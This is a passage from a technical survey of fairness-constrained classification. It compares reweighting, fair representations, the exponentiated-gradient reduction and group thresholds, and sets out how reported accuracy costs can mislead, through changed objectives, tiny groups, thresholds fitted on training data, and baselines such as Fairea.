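| Group A, would repay | 480 | 0.9 | 432 |
| Group A, would default | 120 | 1.4 | 168 |
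| Group B, would repay | 240 | 1.2 | 288 |
| Group B, would default | 160 | 0.7 | 112 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 72%. If the model can use group membership and learns the true scores, the weights have the same effect as moving the thresholds. Selecting a person lowers the weighted error if η times the positive weight exceeds (1 − η) times the negative weight, so the threshold is the negative weight divided by the sum of the two weights. That gives 0.61 in group A and 0.37 in group B.

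In case 2, where two equal groups have scores uniform on [0, 1] and [0, 0.5], reweighting moves the thresholds to 0.625 and 0.357. The gap in selection rates falls from 50 points to 8.9, and accuracy falls by 2.82 points, almost the same as the smallest possible loss at that gap, 2.81 points. But reweighting falls well short of demographic parity because the weights depend only on base rates, not on the remaining gap. In case 3, where every label is certain, the weights change no decisions and the gap stays at 25 points.

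*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) found that reweighting gave efficient trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on four datasets but often left a substantial gap between groups. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) found that, for logistic regression on the Adult dataset, reweighting brought most fairness measures closer to zero across a range of thresholds, with balanced accuracy similar to that without reweighting.

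### Learned fair representations

Richard Zemel and colleagues introduced learned fair representations in 2013. Their method replaces each person's inputs with new ones that reveal as little as possible about group membership, and developers can then train any classifier on them. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) describes the goal as a representation on which every classifier is fair, which is a stronger requirement than finding one fair classifier.

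The method places a fixed number of reference points, called prototypes, among the training data. It describes each person by a set of probabilities, one for each prototype, with higher probabilities for nearer prototypes. It then adjusts the prototypes to minimize a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the difference between the groups' average probabilities for each prototype
- the error in reconstructing the original inputs from the prototypes
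- the error in predicting the label

Representing the inputs with a few prototypes can reduce accuracy because the prototypes hold less information than the original inputs, and part of their capacity goes to reconstructing details that do not help predict the label. If income predicts repayment and also differs between groups, the method removes some of the information about income for everyone. The classifier may then be unable to tell a safe borrower from a risky one within the same group, whereas group thresholds leave the ranking within each group intact.

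Cruz and Hardt found that learned fair representations could achieve small gaps, but with a large loss of accuracy. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (50% for random scores). On the Folktables health-insurance task, AUROC fell from 81.2% without a constraint to 63.0% in every test where the method met the limit on the gap.

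Pre-processing has practical advantages. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) points out that an organization can process data before releasing them, so it does not have to rely on the recipient's skill or good faith. The processed data also work with older systems whose training procedure nobody can change. According to the paper, however, in-processing should give better trade-offs, because it adjusts the decision boundary for accuracy and fairness together.

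### The exponentiated-gradient reduction

Agarwal and colleagues turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary weighted ones. Their algorithm needs labelled training data with group membership, a constraint with some slack, and a learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples. It looks for the classifier with the lowest value of

error rate + sum over all limits of λ × (gap − slack)

Each λ is a fine for exceeding one of the limits. The algorithm works as follows:

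1. Train a classifier that minimizes the error rate plus the current fines.
2. Measure its gaps on the training data, then raise the fines for the limits it exceeds. Each fine grows exponentially with the total violation so far.
3. Repeat until neither a different classifier nor different fines could improve the result by more than a chosen tolerance.
4. Return all the classifiers trained along the way. To decide a case, pick one of them at random.

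For demographic parity with two groups, the algorithm adds a penalty δ₁ for selecting anyone in group 1 and a penalty δ₀ for selecting anyone in group 0, where p₁δ₁ + p₀δ₀ = 0. One penalty is therefore negative and rewards selection. The expected loss is 1 − η + δ for selecting a person with score η and η for rejecting them, so the best threshold is 1/2 + δ/2. Setting δ₁ = t/p₁ and δ₀ = −t/p₀ gives exactly the optimal thresholds for demographic parity. The algorithm in effect finds t by trial and error.

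The penalties are also equivalent to a set of weights, so the method is easy to compare with reweighting. The table shows case 2 for a model that learns the true scores and can use group membership.

| | No constraint | Reweighting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on positives in group 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weight on negatives in group 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| Weight on positives in group 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
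| Weight on negatives in group 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Thresholds in groups 1 and 0 | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0.625 and 0.357 | 0.667 and 0.333 |
| Gap in selection rates | 50 points | 8.9 points | 0 |
| Accuracy cost | 0 | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |

Reweighting sets the weights once, while the reduction keeps adjusting them until the gap is within the slack.

Some avoidable loss remains in practice. The algorithm measures errors and gaps on a sample, and for most types of model the resulting error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The error in the gaps depends on the number of examples in each group, so the constraint is less reliable when a group is small. Stopping early and capping the fines also add error. Developers can reduce both of these errors by running the algorithm for longer, but halving the tolerance quadruples the maximum number of rounds in Agarwal and colleagues'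 proof.

The proof also assumes that the learning algorithm finds the best classifier of its type in every round, and it compares the result only with mixtures of classifiers of that type. If the type is too simple for the data, the algorithm does not recover the accuracy lost as a result.

Because the classifier is chosen at random, two people with identical records can receive different decisions. The method also requires storing every intermediate model, which *FIFA* (2022) notes is less feasible for very large models. A grid search instead trains one model for each of many settings of the penalties and keeps the best. With two groups, demographic parity requires searching over only one number. With four groups, it requires three and equalized odds requires six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider computationally impractical.

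"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" (Agarwal et al., 2018) compared its reduction method with three others on the Adult, COMPAS, Law School and Dutch census datasets. The reduction matched or beat all of them, within statistical uncertainty. Group-specific thresholds removed the gaps between groups but sometimes had a higher error rate than the reduction at a similar gap.

### Group-specific thresholds

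Post-processing starts with a finished model. It needs the model's scores and the true labels and group membership of some cases, ideally ones the model did not train on. Narla tested this method because developers can add it to any classifier already in use.

For equalized odds, the method chooses a true positive rate and a false positive rate for each group, within the ROC hulls described earlier. It minimizes the overall error rate,

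P(Y = 0) × FPR + P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR)

while keeping the difference between any two groups within the slack on both rates. The error rate and the limits are all linear in the chosen rates, so standard software can find the exact optimum, usually in a few seconds. The output is a threshold for each group or a random mixture of two thresholds. In an example by Cruz and Hardt, exact equality required random decisions but a slack of 0.05 did not.

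Any avoidable loss comes from errors in the scores and, as with demographic parity, from fitting the thresholds on a small sample.

Thresholds can do badly when the most accurate model leaves out information that a fairer one would need. Suppose half of each group is positive, and a model can use only one of two medical tests, each equally accurate for positive and negative cases. Test 1 is right for 90% of group A but no better than chance for group B. Test 2 is right for 75% of both groups. If group A makes up 90% of patients, a model using test 1 is 86% accurate and one using test 2 is 75% accurate.

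Post-processing the more accurate model for equalized odds makes group A's decisions as uninformative as group B's, so accuracy falls to 50%. An in-processing method could choose test 2 and keep accuracy at 75%. If the model can use both tests, post-processing with thresholds on its scores would also reach at least 75%. Blake Woodworth and colleagues published more general counterexamples in 2017, so whether thresholds work well depends on how close real models' scores are to the true probabilities.

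### Unprocessing and the 11,000-model comparison

Cruz and Hardt argued that many earlier studies had compared thresholds with other methods unfairly, in two ways.

One error is comparing methods at different levels of slack. Studies usually set thresholds to give exact equality between groups, while pre- and in-processing methods typically left a gap. In the earlier example of groups A and B, exact equalized odds gives 70% accuracy and a slack of 0.05 gives 72.5%. A method that left a gap of 0.05 would therefore appear 2.5 points better than thresholds at exact equality, even if the two were equally accurate at the same gap.

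The other error is comparing methods that start from different models. If a new method uses gradient boosting (a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) and the threshold method uses logistic regression, the new method may look better only because its scores are more accurate.

To correct this second error, Cruz and Hardt take a model trained with a fairness method and choose the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy with no constraint, a step they call unprocessing. This shows how accurate the model would be without the constraint, so it can be compared with ordinary models. They can then choose new thresholds for the same scores to meet the constraint with any level of slack. Unprocessing barely changes ordinary models, because a threshold of 1/2 is already the most accurate for every group when scores are calibrated within each one.

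They compared 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method:

| Fairness method | Type | Learning algorithms | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | gradient boosting, random forest, neural network, logistic regression | 4 |
| Learned fair representations | pre-processing | the same four | 4 |
| Correlation remover | pre-processing | the same four | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | in-processing | the same four | 4 |
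| Grid search | in-processing | all except the neural network | 3 |
| FairGBM | in-processing | gradient boosting | 1 |

For each combination they trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 1,000 models per evaluation. They ran 11 evaluations on six datasets: the five Folktables tasks with four racial groups, the same five tasks with two groups, and MEPS with three groups. This took about 20,500 hours of processor time.

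In each evaluation, "Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" used validation data to reset the group thresholds of all 1,000 models for maximum accuracy, ignoring fairness, and kept the most accurate model. It then adjusted that model's group thresholds to meet different limits on equalized-odds violation. On separate test data, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as every original model at each level of violation, within 95% confidence intervals.

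The correlation remover produced the most accurate model on the commuting and employment tasks, and grid search did so on the task of predicting whether people had moved, so ordinary training was not always the most accurate. These methods sometimes produced better scores, possibly because they used more computing power. Exponentiated gradient took at least ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. Once the better scores were available, thresholds still gave the best trade-off.

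Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds, and only on tabular data, where they believe gradient boosting comes close to the true probabilities. Some of the evaluations were easy because, with only two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five Folktables tasks, and below 0.01 on two of them. The MEPS results had wide confidence intervals, so they are weaker evidence that thresholds are best on smaller datasets.

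### Later comparisons

Defrance and colleagues compared ten methods, including Cruz and Hardt's. On the health-insurance task, an ordinary model was 78.8% accurate. They required each group's selection rate to be within 10% of the overall rate, checking attributes such as sex and race separately. Only two methods met this limit, thresholds with 77.5% accuracy and exponentiated gradient with 49.6%.

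The methods ranked differently when evaluated on scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The threshold method had an AUROC between 68.0% and 69.6%, while a method that penalized gaps in the scores themselves kept it at 81.2%. This result does not contradict Cruz and Hardt, because a yes-or-no decision cannot rank people who receive the same decision. But it makes group thresholds a poor choice when a doctor or loan officer needs to see a fair score.

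Two other papers found little advantage in changing the training process. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained a separate adjustment to an existing model's predictions, and it achieved nearly the same trade-off as adversarial in-processing on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined in- and post-processing on two tabular datasets, and the combination generally performed between the two methods used alone.

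Comparisons can also mislead when methods optimize different measures. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), thresholds chosen to maximize balanced accuracy lowered accuracy for the worst-served group by 13.3 points but balanced accuracy by only 3.2. The other methods did not maximize balanced accuracy.

### When the classifier may not use group membership

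Under the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US lenders generally may not request or consider an applicant's race, but they must still show that their decisions do not discriminate (Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues, 2024, *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*). A lender that sets a different threshold for each racial group has to consider race in every decision, whereas reweighting and the exponentiated-gradient reduction need group membership only during training.

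An attribute-blind classifier, which cannot use group membership, has to rely on inputs that are correlated with it. Let π be the probability that a person belongs to group 1, given their other inputs, and let η now be the probability that they are positive given those same inputs. The reasoning behind the thresholds for demographic parity then gives

threshold = 1/2 + (t/2) × (π/p₁ − (1 − π)/p₀)

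When π is 1 or 0, this is the usual threshold for group 1 or group 0. If the groups are equal in size and a person has a 70% chance of belonging to group 1, rejecting that person closes the gap by only 40% as much, on average, as rejecting a known member of group 1. The classifier therefore has to change more decisions, including some based on more certain predictions. It also treats people according to the group they resemble, so a member of group 0 whose inputs are typical of group 1 faces a higher threshold, even if the constraint is meant to help group 0.

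Lazri and colleagues estimated this additional loss on Adult, Law School and the Dutch census. They trained a generator to imitate each dataset, produced a million synthetic records and divided them into 256 cells of similar people. They used linear programming to find the most accurate classifier under each constraint, with and without access to group membership. Because both classifiers are the best possible for the approximated data, the difference in their accuracy reflects the missing group membership and not a poor training method.

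Most criteria, applied alone, reduced accuracy only slightly when the classifier could use group membership. The losses were larger for some pairs of criteria and for blind classifiers, which cannot use group membership. When the groups had to have equal accuracy and equal false positive rates, the best blind classifier was 3 points less accurate than the best attribute-aware one on Adult and 10 points less accurate on Law School. These figures apply to a strict pair of criteria and a coarse approximation of the data, so they do not show how much accuracy a lender would lose under demographic parity alone.

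In the same study, a classifier could satisfy a group constraint by giving very different scores to similar people in neighbouring cells. Requiring similar people to receive similar scores prevented this but could reduce accuracy considerably, especially for blind classifiers.

Some post-processing methods do not need recorded group membership. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), *OxonFair* can set thresholds using an inferred group. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) trains a second model that uses a person's inputs and original score to decide whether to change the decision. Both are limited by how much the inputs reveal about group membership, and Cruz and Hardt's results do not apply to them.

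Some lenders separate the staff who build models from a compliance team that can see protected attributes. The modelling team should receive only data from which it cannot deduce group membership. Lazri and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a fair classifier loses when a transformation makes the groups' inputs as similar as possible. For pairs of group-fairness criteria, the average additional loss was between 0.5 and 2.6 points. Accuracy is a different measure from AUROC, and the datasets differ too, but the result suggests that much of the loss from learned fair representations is avoidable.

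### Tuning for fairness

A developer can sometimes narrow a gap without measurable loss of accuracy by training many models and choosing among them. Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, trained 96 ordinary neural networks with different settings and kept the most accurate. They then trained 960 networks with each of two in-processing methods, combining the same 96 settings with ten strengths of fairness penalty, and chose the fairest network that was at least as accurate as the ordinary one on development data.

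The table shows test results for one of the methods, adversarial debiasing, which works much like Zhao and Gordon's training method. The Bank dataset records whether customers accepted a savings offer, and the Heritage Health dataset contains patient records. The gaps are differences in selection rates.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair | F1, ordinary | F1, fair | Gap, ordinary | Gap, fair |
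|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race) | 68.8% | 69.4% | 0.635 | 0.633 | 14.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Adult (sex) | 85.4% | 85.6% | 0.665 | 0.661 | 18.4 points | 14.9 points |
| Bank (age) | 89.7% | 89.7% | 0.288 | 0.284 | 1.0 point | 0.8 points |
| Heritage Health (age) | 86.0% | 86.4% | 0.752 | 0.760 | 39.7 points | 38.9 points |

Accuracy did not fall on any dataset, but the gap shrank greatly only on COMPAS. The ordinary networks overfitted most on COMPAS, and the fairness penalty reduced the overfitting. The COMPAS test set has about 1,440 people, so the accuracy gain of 0.6 points is about nine more correct predictions, well within sampling error.

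Islam and colleagues also selected the fair networks from ten times as many candidates as the ordinary networks. When they kept the ordinary network's settings and varied only the strength of the penalty, no fair network on Adult or Bank matched the ordinary network's accuracy on the development data. A more even comparison would have used a search of the same size for both kinds of network.

These results are compatible with an unavoidable trade-off. If the ordinary model is below the frontier, better tuning can improve both its accuracy and fairness. Even on the frontier, narrowing the gap in case 2 from 50 points to 40 lowers accuracy by only 0.17 points, a drop that most test sets are too small to detect.

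### Searching among equally accurate models

Retraining a model with a different random seed or a different sample of the data can also change its gap between groups. This matters in US discrimination law because a firm may be liable if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory policy that meets its business needs equally well. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) studies how long a firm should keep looking for such a model. The search needs group membership only to compare finished models, so a lender that cannot use race in its decisions can also use it.

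One study trained logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting on Adult, Folktables and US mortgage data. For each combination of method and dataset, it drew a sample of 3,000 people, trained 5,000 models on parts of that sample, and repeated the process with 45 samples. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. Choosing the model with the smallest gap therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where this choice could lower accuracy by about 5 points.

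Most of the reduction in the gap came from the first models trained. If models are independent draws from the same training process, the chance that the next one has a smaller gap than all of the previous 60 is 1 in 61, and any improvement is likely to be small. In the experiments, after about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. For some combinations, the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models.

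Hays and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. After each new model, the algorithm calculates an upper limit on the expected benefit of training another, and stops when that limit falls below a value the firm chose. The firm can then show a court that further searching was unlikely to help. The rule is cautious and typically trained tens of models more than necessary, but each cost only a few thousandths of a cent.

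The variation would probably be smaller at a real bank, which might train on hundreds of thousands of records instead of fewer than 3,000. The smallest measured gap is also usually due in part to chance, so that model's gap is likely to be wider on new applicants. It is also unclear how much accuracy a firm has to give up. In 2020 the US housing department said that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some increase in cost would not rule one out.

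## What a reported cost includes besides the constraint

A reported accuracy cost includes the effect of every difference between the constrained model and the baseline, not only the constraint. Setting the two models' thresholds for different objectives can alone add more than ten percentage points. Very small groups, or thresholds fitted on the wrong records, can make a constraint appear to widen a gap between groups that it narrows. Narla's experiments have all three problems and are reported in enough detail to show how much they matter.

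### One tool, eight evaluations

Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer, the group-threshold tool in the Fairlearn toolkit, on data about defendants, incomes, law students, consumer loans, farm loans, medical care and school grades. Two of the eight evaluations used the same Law School file. All eight used logistic regression and gradient boosting, and five also used random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

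Five evaluations reported how much accuracy classifiers lost under demographic parity. The loss was at most 3.5 points on COMPAS and Folktables, and gradient boosting became slightly more accurate on COMPAS. On a set of 395 school records, gradient boosting and random forest each lost 7.6 points. Losses on MEPS ranged from 7.1 to 13.3 points. On Law School, logistic regression lost 14.8 points and gradient boosting 15.9, but random forest lost only 1.0.

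Narla presents the random forest as a counterexample to the idea that a large gain in fairness must come with a large loss of accuracy, but the surprising results are the other two for Law School. As in the lender example, demographic parity cannot force accuracy below the share of the more common label. The table applies this limit to the most accurate baseline model in each evaluation. The label shares for COMPAS and MEPS come from Chen and colleagues.

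| | Best baseline accuracy | Share of the more common label | Most that parity can cost | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.6% | 54.5% | 14.1 points | at most 3.5 points |
| MEPS | 85.9% | 82.8% | 3.1 points | 7.1 to 13.3 points |
| Law School | 91.3% | about 89% | about 2 points | 14.8, 15.9 and 1.0 points |

Something other than the constraint must therefore account for at least 4 points of every MEPS cost and about 12 of the 14.8 points that logistic regression lost on Law School.

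### A change of objective

Most of the excess probably comes from the thresholds. The baseline models used the default threshold of 0.5, which maximizes accuracy when scores are calibrated. For the constrained models, Narla set ThresholdOptimizer to maximize balanced accuracy. The constrained models therefore differed from the baselines in their objective as well as in having a constraint, as Narla acknowledges.

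The best threshold for balanced accuracy is the base rate, b, because selecting a person with score η raises balanced accuracy when

η / b > (1 − η) / (1 − b)

which simplifies to η > b. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves the equivalent rule that a classifier should select a case if its inputs are at least as common among positives as among negatives.

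On Law School, this moves the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.89, even without a fairness constraint. The model then predicts that a student with an 85% chance of passing the bar exam will fail, which is wrong 85% of the time. On COMPAS, the two labels are almost equally common, so the threshold barely moves. This may be why the reported costs were much lower there.

Case 2, where two equal groups have scores uniform on [0, 1] and [0, 0.5], shows the two effects separately.

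| Classifier | Thresholds in groups 1 and 0 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for accuracy, no constraint | 0.500 and 0.500 | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Tuned for balanced accuracy, no constraint | 0.375 and 0.375 | 72.7% | 72.5% |
| Tuned for balanced accuracy, with parity | 0.500 and 0.250 | 68.8% | 70.0% |

Comparing the first and last rows, as Narla's design does, gives an accuracy loss of 6.3 points, of which the change of objective accounts for 2.3. The same comparison shows no loss in balanced accuracy. When both classifiers maximize the measure being reported, parity lowers accuracy by 4.2 points or balanced accuracy by 2.5 points.

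The clearest example in Narla's results is Lending Club, a set of consumer loans in which 20% of borrowers defaulted. Before the constraint, gradient boosting predicted default for under 4% of borrowers in every income quartile. Afterwards it predicted default for about 40% in every quartile. The gap between quartiles had been only 2.4 points, so closing it required changing far fewer predictions than this.

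Narla did not report accuracy for Lending Club, but the flagging and default rates limit how high it could be. If 40% of borrowers are flagged and only 20% default, at least 20% of all borrowers are flagged wrongly, so the constrained model can be at most about 80% accurate. A lender would get the same accuracy by predicting that nobody defaults.

After the constraint, the model flags about ten times as many low-income borrowers, but a ratio of the rates doesn't show this increase. The model originally flagged the lowest income quartile 2.78 times as often as the highest, and the constraint brought the ratio to 0.97, which looks like a large improvement for low-income borrowers. Predicted defaults also rose for the farm loans, from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, while the actual rate was 5%.

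Narla did not compare the constrained model with an unconstrained model whose threshold was tuned for balanced accuracy. Subtracting the constrained model's accuracy from the unconstrained model's would have removed the effect of the changed objective. Alternatively, Narla could have maximized accuracy under the constraint, which is Fairlearn's default.

*demo reject option classification.ipynb*, a demonstration for IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, controls for the objective by tuning an ordinary logistic regression for balanced accuracy before comparing it with a method that changes the decisions closest to the threshold. On COMPAS, the method reduced the gap in selection rates between men and women from 27 percentage points to 3, and balanced accuracy fell only from 67.7% to 67.5%. On Adult, it reduced the gap from 36 points to 3, but balanced accuracy fell from 74.2% to 59.7%. The loss can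 therefore be large even when the objective is the same, although the method may have caused some avoidable loss on Adult.

### Groups with fewer than 30 people

An accuracy cost means little unless readers also know how much the constraint reduced the gap between groups. Narla measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates, however small those groups were. The COMPAS test set had 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. The Folktables test set had 20,000 people, including five in one Alaska Native category and 25 in a combined American Indian and Alaska Native category.

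In a group of seven, changing one decision moves the selection rate by about 14 percentage points, so Narla recalculated the gaps using only groups with at least 30 test records.

| | Gap before and after, all groups | Gap before and after, groups of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 to 71.4 points | 38.5 to 18.7 points |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 to 71.4 points | 20.2 to 16.3 points |
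| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 85.7 to 57.1 points | 36.1 to 20.0 points |
| Folktables, logistic regression | 30.1 to 34.8 points | 30.1 to 11.4 points |
| Folktables, random forest | 29.0 to 19.3 points | 27.6 to 17.7 points |
| Folktables, gradient boosting | 30.2 to 37.3 points | 30.2 to 7.8 points |

The constraint appears to widen the gap for four of the six models when all groups are included, but it narrows the gap for all six when the smallest groups are excluded. The COMPAS figures of 57.1, 71.4 and 85.7 points equal 4/7, 5/7 and 6/7, so they probably reflect a few decisions about the seven Asian defendants.

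Removing eight of the 1,235 COMPAS records can change accuracy by less than a point, but it changes the constraint's apparent effect on the gap between groups. For logistic regression, the constraint lowers accuracy by at most 3.5 points, and the gap either widens by 17 points or shrinks by half, depending on whether those eight records are included. Leaving out small groups makes the measurement more stable, but then nobody checks how the model treats them.

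Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the measured gap between the highest and lowest group rates is larger on average than the true gap, because random errors push some groups' rates up and others' down. If five groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 80%, sampling error alone produces an average gap of about 13 points. A developer who tries to remove this gap may give up accuracy to fix a difference that does not exist.

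Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance between groups instead, and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce:

corrected variance = variance of the groups' measured rates − average of rate × (1 − rate) / group size

Margins of error are usually calculated by repeatedly resampling the test data, which adds more sampling error and requires a second correction. In simulations with 100 groups whose true rates were equal, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while intervals with both corrections contained it more than 99% of the time. On the Adult dataset, the uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed by race and by age. With both corrections, the data were compatible with either a difference or no difference.

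### Thresholds fitted on memorized data

Narla chose the group thresholds using the same records used to train the models, as an example in Fairlearn's documentation does. Narla trained the models with scikit-learn, whose guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* warns against reusing training records to choose thresholds because of the risk of overfitting.

The problem is worst for random forests, which can memorize their training data. Narla's random forests correctly labelled 100% of the training records in the school data and 99.6% in MEPS. Such a model gives most training positives a score near 1 and most training negatives a score near 0. Its scores for new people are much less extreme, so thresholds that produce equal selection rates on the training records can produce very different rates on the test records.

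Narla repeated the procedure, this time holding out a quarter of the training data from model fitting and choosing the thresholds on that quarter. The table shows the gaps in selection rates for the random forests.

| | Original design, before and after | Thresholds from unseen records, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| School grades | 23.5 to 36.3 points | 23.5 to 0.7 points |
| MEPS | 8.9 to 25.3 points | 8.6 to 3.7 points |

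In the original design, the random forest on the school data lost 7.6 points of accuracy while its gap grew by more than half. Choosing the thresholds on records held out from training almost eliminated the gap. Narla did not report accuracy for this check, so the effect on the accuracy loss is unknown. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, which memorize less, thresholds chosen on held-out records reduced the gap less than those chosen on training records. Holding out data also has a drawback, because it leaves fewer records for training and for choosing thresholds.

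The two checks also change Narla's main conclusion about when the tool works. Among the 14 combinations of model and evaluation with an initial gap above 20 points, the constraint originally narrowed the gap in 9. Leaving out small groups raises this to 13, and the gap in the remaining combination also narrows when thresholds are chosen on unseen records. The constraint widened the gap in 3 of the 4 combinations that started below 5 points, where there was little gap to narrow.

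### The Fairea baseline

A method can reduce a gap simply by making a model less useful. Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairea*, introduced a baseline that shows how much accuracy this would lose. It works as follows:

1. Measure the original model's accuracy and its gap between groups.
2. Replace a random 10% of its predictions with the more common label, and measure both again.
3. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, when everyone receives the same label and the gap is zero.
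4. Average many random repetitions and join the points on a graph of accuracy against the gap.

If a share m of predictions is replaced, the expected results are

accuracy = (1 − m) × original accuracy + m × share of the more common label

gap = (1 − m) × original gap

For the lender with 1,000 applicants, replacing half the decisions with approvals reduces the gap in selection rates from 27 points to 13.5 and accuracy from 81.2% to 76.6%. A fairness method that leaves the same gap should be more accurate than that.

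Fairea sorts methods into five regions. A method can improve both accuracy and fairness, worsen both, or improve accuracy but worsen fairness. If it improves fairness but lowers accuracy, the trade-off is good when the result is above the baseline and poor when it is below. The area between the result and the baseline measures how good the trade-off is.

Hort and colleagues tested 12 bias-mitigation methods against a baseline and found poor results in 49% of cases: in 15% the trade-off between accuracy and fairness was worse than the baseline's, and in 34% the method lowered accuracy and widened the gap between groups. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) used the same test and found that its method, FairHOME, beat the baseline in 87.7% of cases.

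A result below the baseline proves that some of the loss was avoidable, because random replacement would have done better. A result above it doesn't prove that the loss was unavoidable, because a method can beat this baseline, which Defrance and colleagues describe as the "worst possible" trade-off, and still be far below the fairness–accuracy frontier.

Narla did not use Fairea, but the formula gives an approximate result. On Law School, logistic regression's gap fell from 32.9 points to 1.0, and its accuracy fell by 14.8 points. Replacing 97% of its predictions would have reduced the gap by the same amount and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Fairea would rate the logistic regression result as a poor trade-off, although much of the accuracy loss probably came from maximizing balanced accuracy instead of accuracy.

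The baseline also depends on the performance measure. Replacing predictions with the negative label can only raise the share of true negatives correctly identified. On that measure, the baseline improves as the gap narrows, so it provides no trade-off for comparison. Chen and colleagues therefore applied Fairea only to five measures that cover both classes, including accuracy and balanced accuracy.

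### Confidence intervals for the trade-off curve

Two trade-off curves can also differ by chance. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, evaluated the same model on two samples of COMPAS test data, and one of the resulting curves looked clearly worse for accuracies between 62% and 66%.

One method estimates the smallest fairness gap achievable at each level of accuracy, with a margin of error. It trains a single neural network that takes the strength of the fairness penalty as an additional input. Changing that input after training traces the whole trade-off curve, which would otherwise require training about 40 separate models.

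The second step uses labelled data that the network has not seen. For n records, one simple formula gives a 95% interval for accuracy of

measured accuracy ± √(ln(40) / 2n)

The margin of error is ±4.3 points for 1,000 records and ±1.4 points for 10,000. For the 1,235 defendants in Narla's COMPAS test set, it is ±3.9 points, which is larger than any accuracy cost Narla found on that set. The formula is conservative, and a comparison of two models on the same people is usually more precise because the models make many of the same mistakes.

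The upper limit on the smallest achievable gap follows directly from a model's accuracy and gap. If a model is at least 80% accurate and its gap is at most 6 points, a gap of 6 points or less is achievable at 80% accuracy. If each of those two bounds holds with 97.5% confidence, the conclusion holds with at least 95% confidence. The limit is valid even if the model is badly trained, though it may then be much too high.

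The lower limit is harder to establish, because a better model might have a smaller gap than the one tested. Taufiq and colleagues train a few more models, usually two, with different penalties. If any of these models does better than the original network, the researchers lower the limit until it lies below all of them. This check is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee the limit, since an untested model could still do better.

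If a method's results lie above the upper limit, some of its loss is probably avoidable, while results between the limits could be the best possible. In tests on two tabular datasets, one image dataset and one text dataset, 45% of the results from adversarial training were above the upper limit, compared with 21% for the exponentiated-gradient reduction and 3% for a method that estimates each group's score distribution. Almost no results fell below the lower limit.

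Other statistical work addresses questions a regulator might ask. In *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Liu and Molinari (2024) developed methods to test whether an existing algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative and to estimate the algorithm's distance from the fairest point on the frontier. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends this approach to cases like lending, where nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid.

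### When two reported costs are comparable

Two reported costs are comparable only if the studies match in the following ways:

- **Measure and objective.** Both studies should report the same performance measure, and each should tune its constrained and unconstrained models for the same objective.
- **Baseline.** The unconstrained models should be equally well tuned. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a well-tuned ordinary model matched or beat specialized fairness methods on several image datasets. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) criticizes an earlier benchmark for testing each method with only one group of settings, because fairness results are sensitive to them.
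- **Criterion and groups.** The studies should use the same fairness criterion, the same formula for the gap, the same groups and the same minimum group size. Defrance and colleagues point out that a model can treat women and Black people fairly on average but still be biased against Black women.
- **Remaining gap.** The constrained models should leave the same gap, since exact equality costs more than a constraint with slack.
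- **Inputs and outputs.** Both classifiers should have the same access to group membership, and both should produce either decisions or scores. Narla's two Law School evaluations used identical data, but only one let the model use race. After the constraint, gradient boosting had a gap of 3.0 points in that evaluation and 1.4 in the other.
- **Test data.** The test sets should have a similar mix of groups and labels. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), the average gap in selection rates on Adult was 138% larger on a random test sample than on an artificially balanced one, for the same eight methods.
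- **Fitting and sampling error.** Both studies should choose thresholds on records that did not train the model, and report margins of error. With about 1,200 test cases in each study, a difference of one or two points between their costs could easily be due to chance.

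## The measured cost on tabular datasets

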